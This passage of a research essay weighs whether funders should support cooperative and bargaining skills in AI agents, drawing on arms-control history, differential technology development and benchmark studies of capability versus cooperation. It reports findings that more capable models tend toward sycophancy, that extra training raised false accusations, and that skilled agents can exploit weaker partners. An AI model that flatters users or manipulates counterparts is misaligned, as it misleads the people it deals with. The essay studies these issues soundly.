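Suppose the skill raises Ana and Ben's total from 60 to 66, but a ruthless Ana with a skilled agent can push Ben's share down from 30 to 21. The gain G is then 6 and the harm H is 9, so the skill does more good than harm as long as fewer than 40 percent of dealings are ruthless. The ruthless owner's gain is deliberately left out. The break-even point for simulation is 100 percent in Alice's game, because nobody loses by it, and zero in the guessing game.

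The settings should include all four kinds from the simulation game, and the agents must act in them, not just answer questions. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes how models can answer nearly every question about other people's beliefs correctly and still fail to use that knowledge in their decisions. Smith and colleagues' results are a reason to count false claims even when the instructions forbid them. Testing would also need many trials. Smith and colleagues ran 100 for each combination of models, scenario and instruction, which for a single pair of models was enough to reliably detect only effects of about 13 to 25 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point change in an outcome that happens about half the time takes roughly 1,600 trials in each group.

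Two more comparisons would make the test relevant to every position. In one, a neutral mediator, rather than the agents, has the skill and reveals only the deal it proposes. In the other, nobody has the skill, but each side can run a simple inspection that answers one agreed question.

| Position | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The precedent carries over to agents | The skill's break-even point is high in most settings, and about as high as that of inspection |
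| Skills in agents are a different case | The skill's break-even point is far below that of inspection, above all against unskilled partners |
| Verification tools were never harmless | Inspection also does badly wherever cooperation depends on privacy |
| The lesson applies to tools | The skill does well when the mediator has it and badly when the agents do |

More than one of these could be true. The answer may also depend on how much training an agent gets. In He and colleagues' main experiment, increasing reinforcement from 180 to 240 rounds led to more false accusations and cut the win rate on new games from 54.4 to 44.7 percent. A developer who measured the break-even point throughout training could stop training where that point was highest.

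Researchers would also need to measure how often agents encounter each kind of setting in practice. A skill that works well in trust problems but badly in contests of concealment would suit an agent that hires builders but not one that bids at auctions.

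## Whether outside support changes what gets built

Even if a cooperative skill would do far more good than harm, a funder has no reason to pay for it if it would arrive just as soon and in as good a form without the money. This is the third point of disagreement. The case for applying the arms control precedent to agents depends on outside support making cooperative skills arrive sooner or in a better form. Those who would apply the precedent only to tools think the money would do more good elsewhere.

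### Predicting and timing

Differential technology development requires people to foresee a technology's effects and to change the timing of its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues judge that people can sometimes do both, and they maintain this view in the 2024 journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation*.

Anders Sandberg gives more detail in a chapter that draws on the paper he co-wrote. Prediction can fail badly. In the 1960s Pyotr Ufimtsev worked in the Soviet Union on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers later used a translation of his book in developing the stealth bomber.

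Sandberg thinks a technology's dangers are easier to predict when they follow from its defining feature, as with the energy of a nuclear bomb, or when the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly. AI agents' social skills often improve in small steps, but reading people is not inherently dangerous, and a developer can release a new model to everyone at once.

Waiting for evidence also has drawbacks. The historian of science David Collingridge observed that people know too little about a new technology's harms to control it well, as *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains. Sandberg adds that interested groups rarely notice a technology while they could influence it most. But Sandbrink and colleagues found, in the 2022 working-paper version, that the approach may be useful even after a harmful technology has spread widely.

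In a 2014 passage quoted in the forum article *Differential technological development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that even if a technology is bound to arrive, funding can affect who develops it, when and in what context. Sandberg's example is solar power, which was too expensive to compete at first. The price of a solar module fell by about 20 percent each time total shipments doubled, so ten doublings would cut it to about 11 percent of the original price. Early support can therefore bring forward a technology that the market will want only later.

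Slowing a technology is harder. According to Sandberg, bans tend to fail when a technology is cheap and easy to spread, many people want it, and many parties have a say. Bargaining skill in AI agents meets all three conditions.

One willing funder is enough to speed up a project. Suppose five foundations consider a project independently, and each has a 20 percent chance of funding it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. This protects a useful project if the other foundations misjudge it, but a harmful project is just as likely to be funded by mistake, a problem Sandberg and others call the unilateralist's curse. This is a reason to favor projects whose value is fairly clear, such as a narrow verification tool, over skills whose value is in dispute.

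### Who wanted seismographs, and who wants negotiators

Treaty monitoring had few buyers besides governments. Geologists wanted seismographs too, but had little reason to pay for the ability to tell a small bomb from an earthquake. Governments also wanted to know what their rivals were building, so they would probably have bought good instruments even without any prospect of a treaty.

The Group of Scientific Experts is a better example of support that changed what got built. It spent two decades on common methods that rival countries could agree on, which they did not need for spying on each other. Negotiators in the 1990s could use the group's results, while those in 1963 had to argue with whatever seismology they had. Daley cautions that the group worked within an existing arms control system, and AI has no equivalent.

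Sandberg's chapter ends with a list of conditions that favor differential technology development. He does not apply them to these two cases, so the entries below are inferences:

| Condition | Treaty monitoring | Social skills in AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| People can judge the effects, because they are direct | Mostly | Rarely, since the skills are general |
| The field is understudied or builds on an existing technical core | Yes, in 1960 | It has a core, but developers already work on it |
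| Research funding can move it | Yes | Less for the skills than for tests and shared rules |
| It acts directly on the risk | Yes, on doubts about compliance | Partly, since it can also create doubts |
| People can make it safe | Yes for a seismic station, with difficulty for inspectors | Disputed |

The first row matters most, because Sandberg says the approach is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are unpredictable and mixed.

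The Cooperative AI Foundation, which began with a commitment of $15 million, asks of any research area, "Is this work likely to be done anyway?" It gives priority to improvements over the next 10 to 20 years or longer that would be unlikely without its support. General bargaining skill does poorly by that standard. Hua and colleagues trained their negotiator because friendly models gave in too easily, and any company whose agents buy and sell has the same reason to train one.

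### What to do about a skill that is coming anyway

One conclusion is that cooperative skills don't need outside support, so it should go to measurement, safeguards and tools that the market neglects. Forethought expects companies to build valuable applications soon after they become possible. It thinks outside effort might speed up the most obviously profitable ones by only weeks or months, but could speed up less profitable ones more. Besides funding research, supporters can collect training data, persuade companies to set aside computing power, or build a brand that wary institutions will trust. The Cooperative AI Foundation's plan to pay for new test environments and measures of cooperative success fits this approach to support, as does Cecilia Tilli's proposal to measure agents' properties separately.

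But measuring an ability can speed up its development. Forethought recommends good tests partly for this reason, since developers can train against them and adopt them as targets. Unlike better seismographs, which did not make anyone's bombs more powerful, a public test of how well agents persuade people could help someone build a more persuasive agent.

The other conclusion is that shaping how the skills are built adds little risk, because they are coming anyway. Suppose a bargaining skill will arrive in 12 months and then do 6 units of harm a month. A project to make it safer cuts the harm to 5 units a month but also brings the skill forward by two months. Those two months add 10 units of harm, which the reduction of 1 unit a month offsets within ten months of the original arrival date.

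The result changes if the skill arrives before a safeguard is ready. Suppose software to warn people about manipulative offers is due in month 11, and the skill would do harm of 40 a month without it. The skill now arrives in month 10, which leaves one month without protection. The two early months add harm of 40 + 5, or 45, which the saving takes almost four years to offset.

Steering is also pointless unless it changes the form a skill takes. Sandberg gives some reason to think it could: the first technology in a field can set standards and shape the attitudes and regulations that later ones face. For example, an early rule that agents must disclose whom they work for might last longer than any lead in skill.

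### Whether cooperation comes with general ability

Both conclusions assume that cooperative skills arrive with general progress, and researchers can check this. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, devised a method for safety tests. They worried that developers could present a gain in general ability as a gain in safety. The method has three steps:

1. Collect many models' scores on tests of general ability, such as mathematics and science questions. Rescale each test to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counts for more because of its units.
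2. Find the weighted combination of these tests along which the models differ most, known as the first principal component. A model's position on it is its capability score.
3. Rank the models by capability score and by the safety test, and compare the two orders with a Spearman correlation. It is 1 if the orders are the same, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

Ren and colleagues gave 12 ability tests to 26 chat models and found that a single component, a measure of general ability, captured about 71 percent of the variation in scores. They counted a correlation with this component below 0.4 as low. A test of whether models recognize ethical considerations had a correlation of 0.82, so it mostly measured general ability. A test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, had a correlation of −0.67, which means that more capable models tended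 to behave worse. More capable models seemed better at knowing what is right, but not at acting on it. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on that distinction without measuring, however, because they found it hard to predict which tests would be separate from general ability. This weakens the premise that funders can recognize in advance which abilities need their help.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) reports a cooperation experiment in which ten copies of a model played a 20-round game. Each agent had two tasks at a time, and each task needed four pieces of information, most of which other agents held at the start. Sending a piece cost nothing, the sender kept its own copy, and all agents were instructed to maximize the group's revenue.

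To separate ability from willingness, Yadav and colleagues automated half of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, the result depended on how competently the agents asked for information and finished tasks. When software made every request, it depended on whether the agents shared. Both scores are percentages of perfect play, and d is the difference between a model's two ranks:

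| Model | Competence (rank) | Sharing (rank) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.3 (1) | 18.6 (6) | 25 |
| o3 | 94.9 (2) | 15.2 (8) | 36 |
| o3-mini | 92.1 (3) | 17.2 (7) | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.2 (4) | 99.1 (1) | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3 (5) | 90.7 (2) | 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.5 (6) | 70.5 (4) | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6 (7) | 86.4 (3) | 16 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.4 (8) | 30.1 (5) | 9 |

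For n models, the Spearman correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [n(n² − 1)]

The squared differences add up to 124, so ρ = 1 − 744/504, or about −0.48. The more competent models tended to share less. But the negative correlation comes entirely from OpenAI's three reasoning models, which are at the top of the table. Among the other five models, the correlation is 0.9. With so few models, the result depends on which developers' models are in the sample.

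Yadav and colleagues also compared each group's ordinary result with its model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They found almost no relationship, with a Spearman correlation of 0.08. A small bonus for sharing got the withholding models to cooperate, and explicit instructions roughly doubled the results of models that had struggled with the task itself.

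Those models are now old, and the newest measurement suggests the opposite. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 240 tasks covering eight aspects of teamwork, such as sharing information and refusing an unsafe shortcut. It scored each model only on tasks the model could solve alone, so that a failure in the team would reflect how it worked with others. Even so, across ten of the models, the overall score correlated at 0.85 with an index of general capability. For seven of the eight aspects, the correlation was between 0.75 and 0.95.

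Models with similar general capability can still differ as teammates. Gemini 4 Argon scored 52.6 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 53.4, but Gemini scored 76.6 as a teammate and Fable 65.3.

The remaining side of teamwork, probably the handling of conflict, had a correlation of −0.34. In these conflicts, a teammate presses for a larger share and threatens to leave. Nemotron 3 Ultra, second to last overall, scored highest here, with 53 out of 100, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 8. However, a model got half marks just for holding firm, so one that always did so could score 50 without ever finding the best deal. The leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic found the best deal in only 14 percent of conflicts.

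Disagreement between two cooperation tests is not surprising. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same general ability ranked models in similar orders, while tests of the same safety concept did not. Safety may have several independent parts, so the paper does not conclude that the safety tests are bad. Cooperation may too, in which case a correlation for one test is weak evidence about another.

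A high correlation does not prove that targeted work is useless either. If three models score 50, 51 and 52 in order of capability, the correlation between capability and score is 1, but a project aimed at the skill might still add 20 points. One of Ren's co-authors commented on the forum post *the bitter lesson for ai safety research* that safety work may produce disproportionately large gains where scores barely differ between weak and strong models.

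Developers' choices matter a great deal in any case. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined tests of how safely AI agents behave and found that the link between capability and misaligned behavior weakened when the sample grew to about 41 models. Among models from the same developer, the link averaged close to zero. Models of similar capability had safety scores ranging from 0.19 for DeepSeek-V3 to 0.99 for o3-mini. Affonso's games gave similar evidence for cooperation. So a funder who cannot change when a skill arrives may still affect how agents use it, by persuading developers to train and test for the habits that vary most.

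In Wu's results, sharing information and keeping a team on track improve as models do, so funding work on them would probably change little. Holding out for a fair deal when a partner applies pressure does not seem to improve in the same way, which suggests funding that first. Ben would benefit from an agent that could do it, but Ana could use the same firmness to refuse every deal that was not lopsided in her favor. A project to train it would therefore have to reward the best result for both sides and give nothing for stubbornness.
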